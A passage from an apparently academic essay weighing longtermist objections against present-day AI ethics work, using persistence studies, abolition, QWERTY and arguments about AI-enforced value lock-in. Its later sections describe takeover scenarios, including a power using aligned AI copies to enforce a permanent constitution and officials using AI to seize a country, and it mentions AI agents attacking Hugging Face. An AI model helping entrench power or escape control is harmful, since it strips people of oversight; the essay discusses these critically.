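In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also object to figures like the 5%. Such a number summarizes experts' opinions about something that has never happened, rather than giving a frequency, as it would for repeated coin tosses. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, governments become unable to coordinate, and humanity then fails to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI whose goals conflict with ours, though they say their suspicion about longtermists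 needs empirical research.

Longtermists can reply that opinions are all anyone has about unprecedented events, and that ignoring a risk because nobody can measure it amounts to treating it as zero. Human rights is also an odd example for opponents of the long-run test to use, because it suggests that work on human rights passes that test.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the best option rarely has expected long-run benefits larger than the short-run effects of every available option. This is partly because, he thinks, the chance of a long-run effect usually falls faster than its size grows.

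If effects ten times as large are always a hundred times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds only a tenth as much to the expected value as the one before, so the largest effects hardly count. If they are only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest effects make up most of the expected value. Thorstad argues that most actions are like the first case. He relies on historical research, which has found surprisingly few events with large, lasting effects.

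Possible good and bad effects also tend to cancel. (This is what Thorstad means by "washing out", not fading.) When Rome destroyed Carthage, it changed the course of Western civilisation, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Someone who knows very little about the far future should start by treating good and bad effects as equally likely, and a noisy forecast should then move her only slightly. In a model that Thorstad borrows from economics, she should multiply the forecast by

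$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}$$

where:

- $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the forecast's errors;
- $\sigma_U^2$ is the variance of the effects she thought possible before she saw the forecast.

If the first variance is 99 times the second, $D$ is 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved becomes an expectation of 10.

A longtermist might answer that a hundredth of a trillion lives is still ten billion. But errors may grow with the size of the forecast. If the typical error is as large as the forecast, a bigger forecast beyond a certain point gives a smaller expected value, because $D$ shrinks with the square of the error.

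Finally, people can choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness would put the world on a better course, but a donor with $5,000 cannot find out who they are. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research to identify better options. This works if a few hours of reading would be enough to find them, but Thorstad is concerned with options that are much harder to find.

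Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions and gives the Space Guard Survey as an example. Since the 1990s, this American programme has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He counts it as an exception because avoiding extinction could have a lasting effect, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew what it was paying for. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life if 10 trillion people are still to come.

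That figure seems to be a mistake. He assumes one such impact every 600,000 years and a one-in-a-million chance that it would cause extinction. Those inputs give about $42,000 per life, well above the several thousand dollars it costs to save a life today. But the cost per life falls to far less than a cent with Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion trillion future people, so the example still works for anyone who accepts an estimate of that size.

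Thorstad doubts that work on AI risk is a similar exception. There is much less evidence about an AI takeover than about asteroids, and the AI industry is too large for even rich donors to steer easily. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. In late 2023 the longtermists on OpenAI's board complained about its direction and lost their seats. The effective altruists' money may even have helped build the systems they feared.

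Thorstad and the critic of present-day AI work both hold that the effects of most actions fade. The critic infers that people should work on advanced AI instead, but Thorstad's reasoning can support the opposite advice. If a project on advanced AI has no reliable lasting effect either, a donor should compare its effects over the next few decades with those of the repair, which keeps some people out of jail.

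Thorstad and longtermists disagree about whether work on AI risk is like the asteroid survey. Longtermists can say that OpenAI was one bad bet, and that evidence of danger has grown, for instance when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But evidence that AI systems misbehave isn't evidence that a particular grant makes them safer. Thorstad claims only that longtermists have to make the case for reducing existential risk separately for each decision, not that he has refuted it. Where they can't make that case, the criticism of present-day work fails, even though the effects of that work do fade.

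### Who gains from talk about the far future

In her 2016 *New York Times* essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford said that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that an intelligent machine was perhaps the biggest threat to them. But "for those who already face marginalization or bias," she wrote, "the threats are here" (quoted in Boing Boing). Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

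The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and trace them to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the people building AGI use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they based their argument on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and projects, and histories of eugenics.

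Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and objects that it treats very different beliefs as one movement. Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, an idea can have ugly origins and still be true. Their argument about testing is stronger. According to an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a clear and limited scope, which a longtermist who fears an AI takeover could also support.

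Loi and colleagues are more concerned with companies' incentives. They think extinction is a convenient risk for an AI company to discuss. If the company keeps its systems under control, it makes money, and if it loses control and everyone dies, profits won't matter. Being held accountable for a biased product, however, could cost it money now. Loi and colleagues also complain that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask only how to make it safe, when citizens should be deciding which AI systems they want and who may build them. AlgorithmWatch's alternative includes tools for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, with contributions from a wide range of people.

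The point about incentives is too simple. A person who takes extinction seriously may want a law that stops a company from training its next model, which would threaten the company's business far more than an audit. But a company can talk about extinction in general terms while opposing any such law, so whether concern about extinction helps AI companies depends largely on what longtermists ask governments to do.

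Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to test whether concern about the future takes attention from present victims. If it does, that is a reason to talk less about the far future, and a longtermist might agree if the neglect weakened courts or elections she wanted to preserve. But it wouldn't show that repairing a score has lasting effects, or that lasting effects don't matter, so the political argument doesn't answer the criticism. It works better as a warning to governments about using the long-run test, because people can check how a county's score affected defendants and hold someone responsible, whereas nobody will be accountable for a bad forecast about the year 3000.

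Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but they object to calculations in which the number of future people can outweigh anyone's rights. They also hope that today's decisions will leave behind institutions that can handle whatever problems arise later. That hope rests on a claim about long-run effects, which needs the same kind of evidence as longtermists' claims.

### A catastrophe within a lifetime

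The blogger Scott Alexander takes AI catastrophe very seriously but thinks that people trying to prevent it rarely need to mention the far future. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), he cites a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that AI turned out to be dangerous, it might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know, so they could want to prevent this without caring about the year 30,000. *A case against strong longtermism* attributes a similar view to the journalist Matthew Yglesias.

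Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth 7,000 present lives, which effective charities could save for about $30 million. So even without counting future people, work on AI risk can compete with those charities if $30 million lowers the risk by at least one in a million. He thinks it could probably do much better, but this is a guess, and the comparison depends on it. $30 million would save less than a hundredth of a present life in expectation at the rate in Tarsney's model, which is deliberately cautious and concerns pandemics. Someone who believes in rates like that has to count benefits to the far future to justify the work.

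Alexander's argument isn't enough to justify work on present-day AI issues. A 5% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any harm from bail scores. But his argument does remove one objection to correcting the scores, which is that the benefits won't last. Someone who survives a catastrophe in 2040 will also be dead within a century or so. If we count only people now alive, we have to compare both kinds of work by how many of those people they help, by how much and at what cost. Present-day work may still have little long-run effect, but that no longer matters to the choice.

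MacAskill replied in a comment. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he expects short-term and long-term thinking to lead to different priorities. AI could entrench bad values permanently without killing anyone, and he believes this accounts for a large share of the value the future could lose. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave. Others might decide that the benefits of advanced AI to people now alive are worth the risk.

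Suppose, for example, that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. In expectation, that would save about 80 million of the people now alive. But around 60 million people die every year, or 600 million over ten years. If advanced AI could prevent more than about one in seven of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. A longtermist would still want the delay, because extinction would also prevent trillions of later lives. A campaign that mentioned only the danger to people now alive could therefore win supporters who later opposed slowing AI down.

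## How long social and political changes have lasted

People who dismiss present-day AI work assume that most social changes fade within a few generations, while its defenders assume that some last longer. History provides evidence on both assumptions, at least over a few centuries. But an old law that is still in force doesn't by itself show that the original vote had a lasting effect, because the same law might exist today even if its supporters had lost.

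Researchers try to get around this with persistence studies. They find places or decisions that once differed almost by chance, and measure how different they are generations later. A referendum that passes with 50.1% of the vote has almost the same support as one that fails with 49.9%. If the two policies have very different fates, the result of the vote is probably the reason.

### Laws that barely passed

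*Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, compares policies that barely passed in American state referendums with policies that barely failed. It covers more than 800 policies since 1900 whose referendum results were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt, mostly in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap between the two groups narrowed much more slowly.

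Advocates often try again after losing. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that towns where a land conservation measure barely fails later hold, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passes. So a campaign that wins a close vote can take credit for only about 40 percentage points of the 80%.

That is still a large effect. Suppose it shrinks by a constant percentage each year, from 100 points on the day of the vote to 40 points a century later. A law that does the same amount of good each year it is in force would then produce about 109 years' worth of good that would not have happened otherwise. A repaired bail score whose benefit halves every ten years would produce about 14 years' worth. If the vote's effect kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be 16 points after two centuries and about 0.01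 points after a thousand years. Freitas-Groff expects considerably more than 16 points after two centuries, because most of the fading happened early, but this is an extrapolation.

The most likely explanation for why policies last is that people stop paying attention to them. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in force, or that having a policy builds support for it. A policy's topic and projected cost made little difference to whether it lasted. Policies were less likely to last when they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the vote.

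Elections have shorter effects than laws do, because politicians eventually retire, while a law stays in force until someone repeals it. According to *Longterm consequences of election results*, electing a Republican instead of a Democrat makes conservative votes in the legislature about 40 percentage points more likely, and the difference lasts more than a decade in the US House and more than two decades in the Senate.

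However, a policy can stay in force without having an effect. A rule about bail scores could remain in force for a century after courts stopped using the scores.

### Forced labour in Peru and the slave trade in Africa

Other persistence studies compare places. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish colonial rulers made certain districts of Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their working-age men to the mines each year, under a system called the mita. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares places just inside the mita area's border with places just outside it, much as Freitas-Groff compared cases just above and below the 50% line.

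Households in districts once subject to the mita, a forced labour system, consume about 25% less today than those in nearby districts, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common. Dell traces the difference to land ownership and public services. The mita districts historically had fewer large landowners and less education, and they now have worse road connections. If she is right, the harm has continued for two centuries after the forced labour ended. Showing that wrongful detentions in Broward County will hurt the defendants' great-grandchildren would require evidence of this kind.

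*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combines a 2005 survey of Africans with estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. In the survey, people whose ancestors belonged to heavily raided groups trusted their neighbours and relatives less.

Low trust could instead have led to more slave-taking, since groups with little trust to begin with may have been easier to raid or more willing to sell people. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used how far each person's ancestors had lived from the coast. That distance affected how many people the traders took, and they argue that it has no other connection with trust today once they allow for where the person lives now. They also found that most of the effect seemed to remain among people who had moved away from their ancestors' homeland, which suggests that families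 pass it on through norms and beliefs. If so, the study is a rare measurement of a norm lasting for more than a century.

### Kelly's objection

*Persistence a critical review* (2023), on the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, asks separately whether old differences persist, whether historical data can show what caused them, and whether culture passes them on. The economist Morgan Kelly, who has concentrated on the question of cause, argues that because neighbouring places resemble each other, a study of hundreds of villages may contain far less information than it seems to.

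Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, took 27 well-known studies and replaced the historical variable with random noise that had a realistic geographical pattern. The noise often fitted the modern data as well as the historical variable had. Conley and Kelly (2024) explain why in a later paper with the same title. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave them two unrelated characteristics, each of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test should find a false connection in about 5% of such cases, but it found one in about 38%. With that much similarity between neighbours, the variance of an average is 20.5 times what it would be if the towns were independent, so the 250 towns give about as much information about the average as 12 independent ones would.

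Broad geographical trends can also produce misleading correlations. Many things in Italy change from north to south, for instance, so almost any two of them will appear to be related. Conley and Kelly reran a leading analysis from each of 30 studies, first with a simple control for such trends and then with a more flexible control and a correction for the similarity of neighbouring places. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The table gives the p-values for the two studies of Peru and Africa. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if history had no effect.

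| Result | Original method | Simple trend control | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell: household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.19, depending on how places are grouped |
| Nunn and Wantchekon: trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |

The finding about trust held under the simple control. It failed only under the stricter one, for which Conley and Kelly also added indicators for three regions around the main cities of western Nigeria. They didn't retest Dell's result on stunted children.

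Conley and Kelly emphasize that these p-values don't rule out lasting effects from the mita or the slave trade. Their correction usually treats a whole study as four large blocks of territory, so an estimate has to be about 3.2 times its standard error, instead of about 2, to be statistically significant. A real effect of moderate size could easily fail that test. But the size of the effects is also in doubt. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

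The main reply is *Persistence*, by another economic historian, Hans-Joachim Voth (2020). He questions whether critiques like Kelly's are statistically valid and concludes that persistence is real, though he wrote this before Conley and Kelly's version appeared. He also concedes that many studies credit the wrong cause and that "p-hacking", or trying analyses until one looks significant, is widespread. In the published version, he tells researchers to take economic geography seriously and stop ritually invoking culture. For example, a port may stay rich because it has a good harbour, whatever its inhabitants believe.

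It seems reasonable to keep some confidence in Dell's result and rather less in Nunn and Wantchekon's. The referendum study is more reliable because it compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed, and the states that barely passed a measure aren't all in the same region.

### What a few centuries of evidence leave out

In *Persistence studies*, Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022) counted 75 articles of this kind in ten leading economics journals since 2001. These articles are a poor guide to how often changes last, because economists choose events whose lasting effects they think they can detect, and journals prefer to publish findings of an effect over findings of none. Freitas-Groff avoided much of this problem by including every close referendum in the states studied.

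The evidence also covers a limited span of time. One study that Conley and Kelly reran links countries' income today to their technology in 1000 BC. Its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.83 when they added the simple trend control. Even if the link were real, it would span only about 3,000 years, or 0.3% of a million years.

A study covering a century or two can't fill this gap, because effects that will last for very different lengths of time look alike at first. Suppose one effect has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending each year and another has a 1-in-10-million chance. The first has a 99% chance of lasting a century, and the second is almost certain to. Over a million years, the second still has about a 90% chance of lasting, while the first has practically none. The historical record can't settle which rate applies, so a longtermist needs a theory of what would end the effect, or an argument that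 the future will be more stable than the past.

### Three tests, and the abolition of slavery

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes judging a change by three things:

- **Significance:** how much better or worse it makes the world while it lasts.
- **Persistence:** how long it lasts.
- **Contingency:** how far it depended on what people did, so that the world would otherwise have gone without it.

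He multiplies them, so a change that scores close to zero on any one of them has little long-run value. The referendums show why contingency should be assessed separately from persistence. Nearly 80% of the policies that passed were still in force after a century, but about half of those would have been in force anyway.

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. Britain's Act of 1833 alone led to freedom for about 800,000 people in its colonies.

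The abolition of slavery has lasted well, but for less time than people tend to assume. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so only in 1981. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century, and the International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. No state now defends slavery as a legal institution, but in most of the world this change is less than two centuries old.

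Historians disagree about how contingent the abolition of slavery was. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies lost their economic importance. On that view, campaigners mostly sped up a change that would have happened anyway. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave system was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The government later paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of its yearly spending, which would be odd if their property had become worthless. The Dutch case also counts against Williams. The Netherlands was rich and commercial but had only a weak abolitionist movement, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

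MacAskill leans towards the view that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that an organised British abolition campaign was far from certain to emerge and owed a lot to the crisis over American independence, which made the British anxious about their moral standing.

However, Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, before the British campaign got going, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. If abolition started in these places for different reasons, it would probably have happened somewhere without the British campaigners. It is less clear that it would have spread everywhere, since Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Brazil stopped importing enslaved people in 1850 after British warships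 entered its ports.

The long-run value of the campaign depends almost entirely on which side of this dispute is right. If slavery in the British colonies would have ended in 1900 without it, the campaigners saved people from 67 years of slavery, an enormous achievement that would make little predictable difference in the year 3000. If slavery would otherwise still be legal in 3000, they did one of the most important things anyone has ever done. There is strong evidence that they changed the date, but much weaker evidence that they changed the final outcome, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

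### The QWERTY keyboard

Technologies can also last because many people already use them. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David described how the keyboard layout of the 1870s became so hard to replace. Its designers had arranged the letters partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned the layout, which led more offices to buy them. A manufacturer could have changed the keys cheaply, but typists didn't want to learn a layout that no employer used, and employers wouldn't buy a machine that no typist could use.

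August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cites US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. If those results are right, the world has been stuck with a worse keyboard for generations because of a problem with metal arms that keyboards no longer have.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's test was badly designed and that Dvorak himself seemed to have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. Liebowitz and Margolis think a standard much worse than an available rival tends not to survive, because somebody can make money by helping people switch.

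Both sides can agree that QWERTY has persisted for about 150 years, and it now appears on phones, which have no mechanical arms to jam. The exact layout also looks contingent, since French and German keyboards differ from it. But the choice of layout has little significance. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, this helps explain why QWERTY has lasted, because people keep a standard when changing it would gain them little.

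Their argument assumes that the people who suffer from a bad standard can abandon it, as typists and their employers can. But defendants can't choose the program that scores them, so a harmful standard for such programs might survive even if replacing it would do far more good than it cost.

### What this means for AI laws, norms and standards

Of the three, an AI law has the best evidence behind it. If AI laws behave like American referendum measures, a narrow victory could easily matter for a century. But AI gets a lot of attention in 2026, and the policies that got attention didn't last as long. If a famous AI bill fails, its supporters will probably try again. Freitas-Groff also found that proposals defeated in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so winning a vote there may affect how strict the law is more than whether there is one.

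An obscure rule that nobody else would have proposed may therefore have the more lasting effect. The yearly review of PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons, is a plausible example. As long as prisons keep using such tools, the review could continue for decades because few people care enough to repeal it.

There is much less evidence that a professional norm would last. Nunn and Wantchekon's study is the most relevant, but it is about trust within families and communities, and the result may not be real. Freitas-Groff guesses that culture is less persistent than policy. Baum's claim that professional norms can endure relied on the norms against slavery and racism. Abolition did last, but laws, courts and, for a time, a navy enforced it. A norm among AI researchers that exists only in the habits of people now working would probably fade as they retired, much as the effect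 of an election does. It would be more likely to last if universities taught it and licensing bodies required it.

A technical standard could outlast both if anyone who abandons it would be worse off. A file format for recording what an AI agent has done might last as QWERTY has, because a company that used a different one would lose the tools and trained staff that everyone else shared. But a company that broke an agreement to keep a model's reasoning readable might get a more capable model and lose nothing, so that agreement, unlike QWERTY, would need continual enforcement to last.

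## Whether advanced AI would undo today's problems or make them permanent

All historical evidence on how long laws and norms last comes from a world without advanced AI. Advanced AI might fix today's problems so easily that work on them now hardly matters. It might instead keep in place whatever rulers, laws and values exist when it arrives, in which case work that influences them could matter more than the historical record suggests.

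### Leaving problems to better AI

The argument for waiting starts with aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intended it to have. Suppose an aligned system arrives in 2031 and is better than any human expert at statistics, law and programming. It could presumably write a fairer bail score than COMPAS in an afternoon, so repairing the score now would only help until then. The AI plays the same role as the other team in the earlier example, which would have repaired the score in 2035 anyway. If the system isn't aligned and kills everyone, repairing the score has no lasting benefit either. So, according to this argument, alignment is the only problem people have to solve themselves.

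For some work this is right. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, then researchers who screen compounds by hand today will mainly help patients who couldn't have waited. Their results will be a tiny part of what doctors know ten years later. (If the AI takes fifteen years instead of five, there will be a lot of those patients.)

Bail scores are different because greater intelligence wouldn't remove the main obstacles. Unless a smarter system predicted reoffending perfectly, somebody would still have to choose between kinds of fairness. Judges would also have to keep following the new score, and in Kentucky they didn't keep following the old one. If a county doesn't want to change anything, an AI that does what the county wants won't help.

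Waiting therefore makes most sense for projects that need only a discovery. It makes less sense for projects that also need voters to change their minds or companies to give up income, because opponents will have AI too. Work against malaria faces no opposing lobby, but a firm that sells hiring software has lawyers, and better AI will make them more effective. AI might help end factory farming by making cultured meat cheaper than chicken, or it might entrench the practice by making chicken sheds more profitable.

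If advanced AI can solve everything, it can presumably do alignment research as well, so the argument also seems to imply that alignment can wait. The usual answer is that someone has to align the first very capable system before it exists, or people may never get another chance. That is a good answer, but it means that whether to work on a problem now depends on whether it must be solved before advanced AI arrives, and alignment may not be the only such problem.

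### Problems that can't wait

Some problems will probably arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group of officials or executives might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country. If they succeeded, they would also control the more capable systems that came later, and nobody else could use those systems to take the power back.

In other cases, people have to act well before the problem arrives. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change, and rules that governments make now about autonomous weapons might still apply when armies have far more capable drones. Presidents and chief executives also usually serve for years, so the ones in office when advanced AI arrives may be people whom voters and boards chose without it in mind.

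Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each believe they have an even chance of building superintelligence first. Both might prefer a treaty that splits the benefits equally to a gamble for all of them. Once one country has won, it has much less reason to sign. Within a country, almost everyone would agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but that agreement will be harder to get once some people can see that they might be in the group.

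Bail scores and hiring software can still be fixed after a delay. A county can correct its bail score in 2035 as easily as in 2026, and much more cheaply if the optimists are right about AI. More defendants will go to jail because of wrong ratings in the meantime, but the county will still be able to correct the score. The case for deferring work is much weaker when waiting would make a problem impossible to fix.

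### How AI could keep an institution in place

William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that we can't expect the future to be as changeable as the past. Unpredictable change can still end in a stable state, as a roulette ball eventually settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers died, their heirs had different ideas, and inventions, rebellions, famines and foreign armies disrupted the existing order. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes.

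His account of AI-enforced institutions comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and it wants its constitution to last. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AI the means to do so. The AI might govern directly, or the government might build police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AI in doubtful cases.
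3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original copy to check that the working versions, which go on learning, still have the original goals.

No human institution has anything like the fourth step. American judges argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant, and MacAskill compares the scheme to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them.

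The first step assumes that people have solved alignment. The fourth step also seems less secure than it sounds. An AI trained in 2040 and reloaded in the year 5000 would have to make decisions about things that didn't exist during its training. Somebody would have to explain them, and whoever did would have some influence over the AI's decisions. So the original goals might survive while their practical meaning changed a lot.

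An immortal ruler could have much the same effect as a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI that closely imitates him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

A less obvious way for values to become fixed is for people to design their successors. After general AI arrives, most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what these systems want. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens he had designed to approve of him. But a democracy could also end up with fixed values if everyone who made a new mind gave it the opinions that were respectable at the time. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, they might stop improving in a society that designs its new members to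 share its current views.

Outsiders could still interfere, which is why concentrated power matters to the argument. MacAskill expects AI that speeds up AI research to turn one country's or alliance's small lead into an overwhelming one. Even without such a lead, stability could last if defence were much easier than attack. He thinks this could be true of distant star systems, so whoever claimed them first might keep them indefinitely.

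### From ten years in power to a million

A government could make its power permanent without having all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether MacAskill's argument works depends on how quickly the leaders get better at keeping power. Suppose the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last, and that the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each. They need to survive seventeen periods to pass a million years, and their chance of doing so is about 17%. If the chance of losing power also halves from one period to the next, their chance of reaching a million years rises to about 81%. But if every period lasts ten years and the chance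 of surviving each stays at 90%, their chance of lasting even a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Past dictators have been more like this last case. The argument works only if the leaders become steadily more secure, which MacAskill expects because of the loyal robots and designed successors.

The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to make anything permanent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have passed it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States now wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the far future. This would show that an early choice can have a permanent effect. It would be weaker evidence that people can foresee such effects, since nobody in 1787 could have known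 that the country would one day lead in computing.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and both now seem equally likely. If a third of the variance disappears by 2100, a well-informed observer will then give one outcome a probability of about 79%. That would be a large change for one century, though much would still be uncertain.

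He presents this figure as his own judgement, without deriving it, and another careful person could easily choose a tenth or a half. He does give reasons to expect a substantial fall. He cites 2025 forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, that put the chance of general AI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks that once people can entrench their values, some will try, as they often have before. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

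Even if the figure is right, it measures how much events will settle, not how much anyone can influence them. For example, if the country with the most computing power was always going to win, its victory would settle a great deal, but campaigning would not have changed the outcome.

### Hanson and Karnofsky on what might keep changing

The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change all the time. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. He also argues that living forever doesn't lead to taking over the world, since bacteria, which biologists until recently thought of as immortal, compete constantly. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI improving so suddenly that it overpowers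 everyone else, which Hanson has long considered unlikely. He expects even a power that ruled the Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

The argument about aliens doesn't help with questions about the next million years. The point about firms and nations is stronger, though the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers it, because a firm can't restore a copy of its founder to check whether it has drifted from its original goals. Hanson's doubt about a takeover is the hardest to answer. MacAskill's later essay allows for several stable powers, but he still considers a dominant country or alliance the likely result, based on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

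Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill favours institutions strong enough to restrain competition between societies, so that people have time to work out what a good future would be. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such institutions than under competition. AI policy now faces a smaller version of this problem, since people would have a strong incentive to seek control of an agency that can stop any company from training a model.

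In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) examines a part of his own argument that he considers underdeveloped. He lists the reasons emperors have never managed to keep their societies unchanged: ageing, generational turnover, governments' inability to watch everything, natural disasters, and competition between societies. Technology could plausibly remove all of these except competition, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

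Karnofsky sees three ways even that might end. The first society to develop the technology could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the major powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements could prove easy to defend. He also notes that an open society can choose lock-in at any time and may then never get out. If an open society had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each century, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years.

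If competition continued, the result might still be predictable. Karnofsky thinks the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings could fill most of the galaxy. That would be bad for many reforms people want now. For example, a limit on surveillance, like Japan's rejection of firearms, would last only as long as it didn't weaken the country that kept it.

He finds lock-in plausible but says he is far from confident in his reasoning, which seems about right. Nobody has observed an AI-enforced institution, and intelligent people have wrongly predicted before that an invention would settle humanity's future. In 1951, for example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under one government with a monopoly of major weapons.

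### Effects that last until the transition

If lock-in is possible, an effect of present-day work only has to last by itself until the transition, rather than for a million years. The transition means the years when advanced AI arrives and may fix who rules and by what values. AI would then preserve the effect.

This makes a large difference to effects that fade, such as those of the repaired score and a narrow referendum victory. The table shows how much of each effect would remain at three possible dates for the transition if the effect began in 2026 and shrank at the constant rate assumed earlier.

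| Effect | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit that halves every ten years | 76% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Narrow referendum victory | 96% | 80% | 51% |

But most things that exist at the transition won't become permanent. A fairer score may well still be in use in Broward County in 2030, but nobody would write it into a world constitution. The routes to permanence that MacAskill describes preserve the power of whoever has it at the time, and the values of those people or their AI. So the useful question about a present-day issue is whether it would change who holds power at the transition or which values prevail then.

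### Four present-day issues

By this test, biased hiring systems matter much less than the other three issues in the table.

| Issue | Who holds power | Which values prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring systems | Little effect, unless wealth at the transition fixes later shares | Little direct effect |
| State surveillance | Strong effect | Indirect effect, through the government it protects |
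| Control of AI by a few firms | Strong effect | Strong effect if those firms choose the values |
| Values trained into assistants | Some effect, if assistants refuse to help seize power | Strong effect if later systems inherit them |

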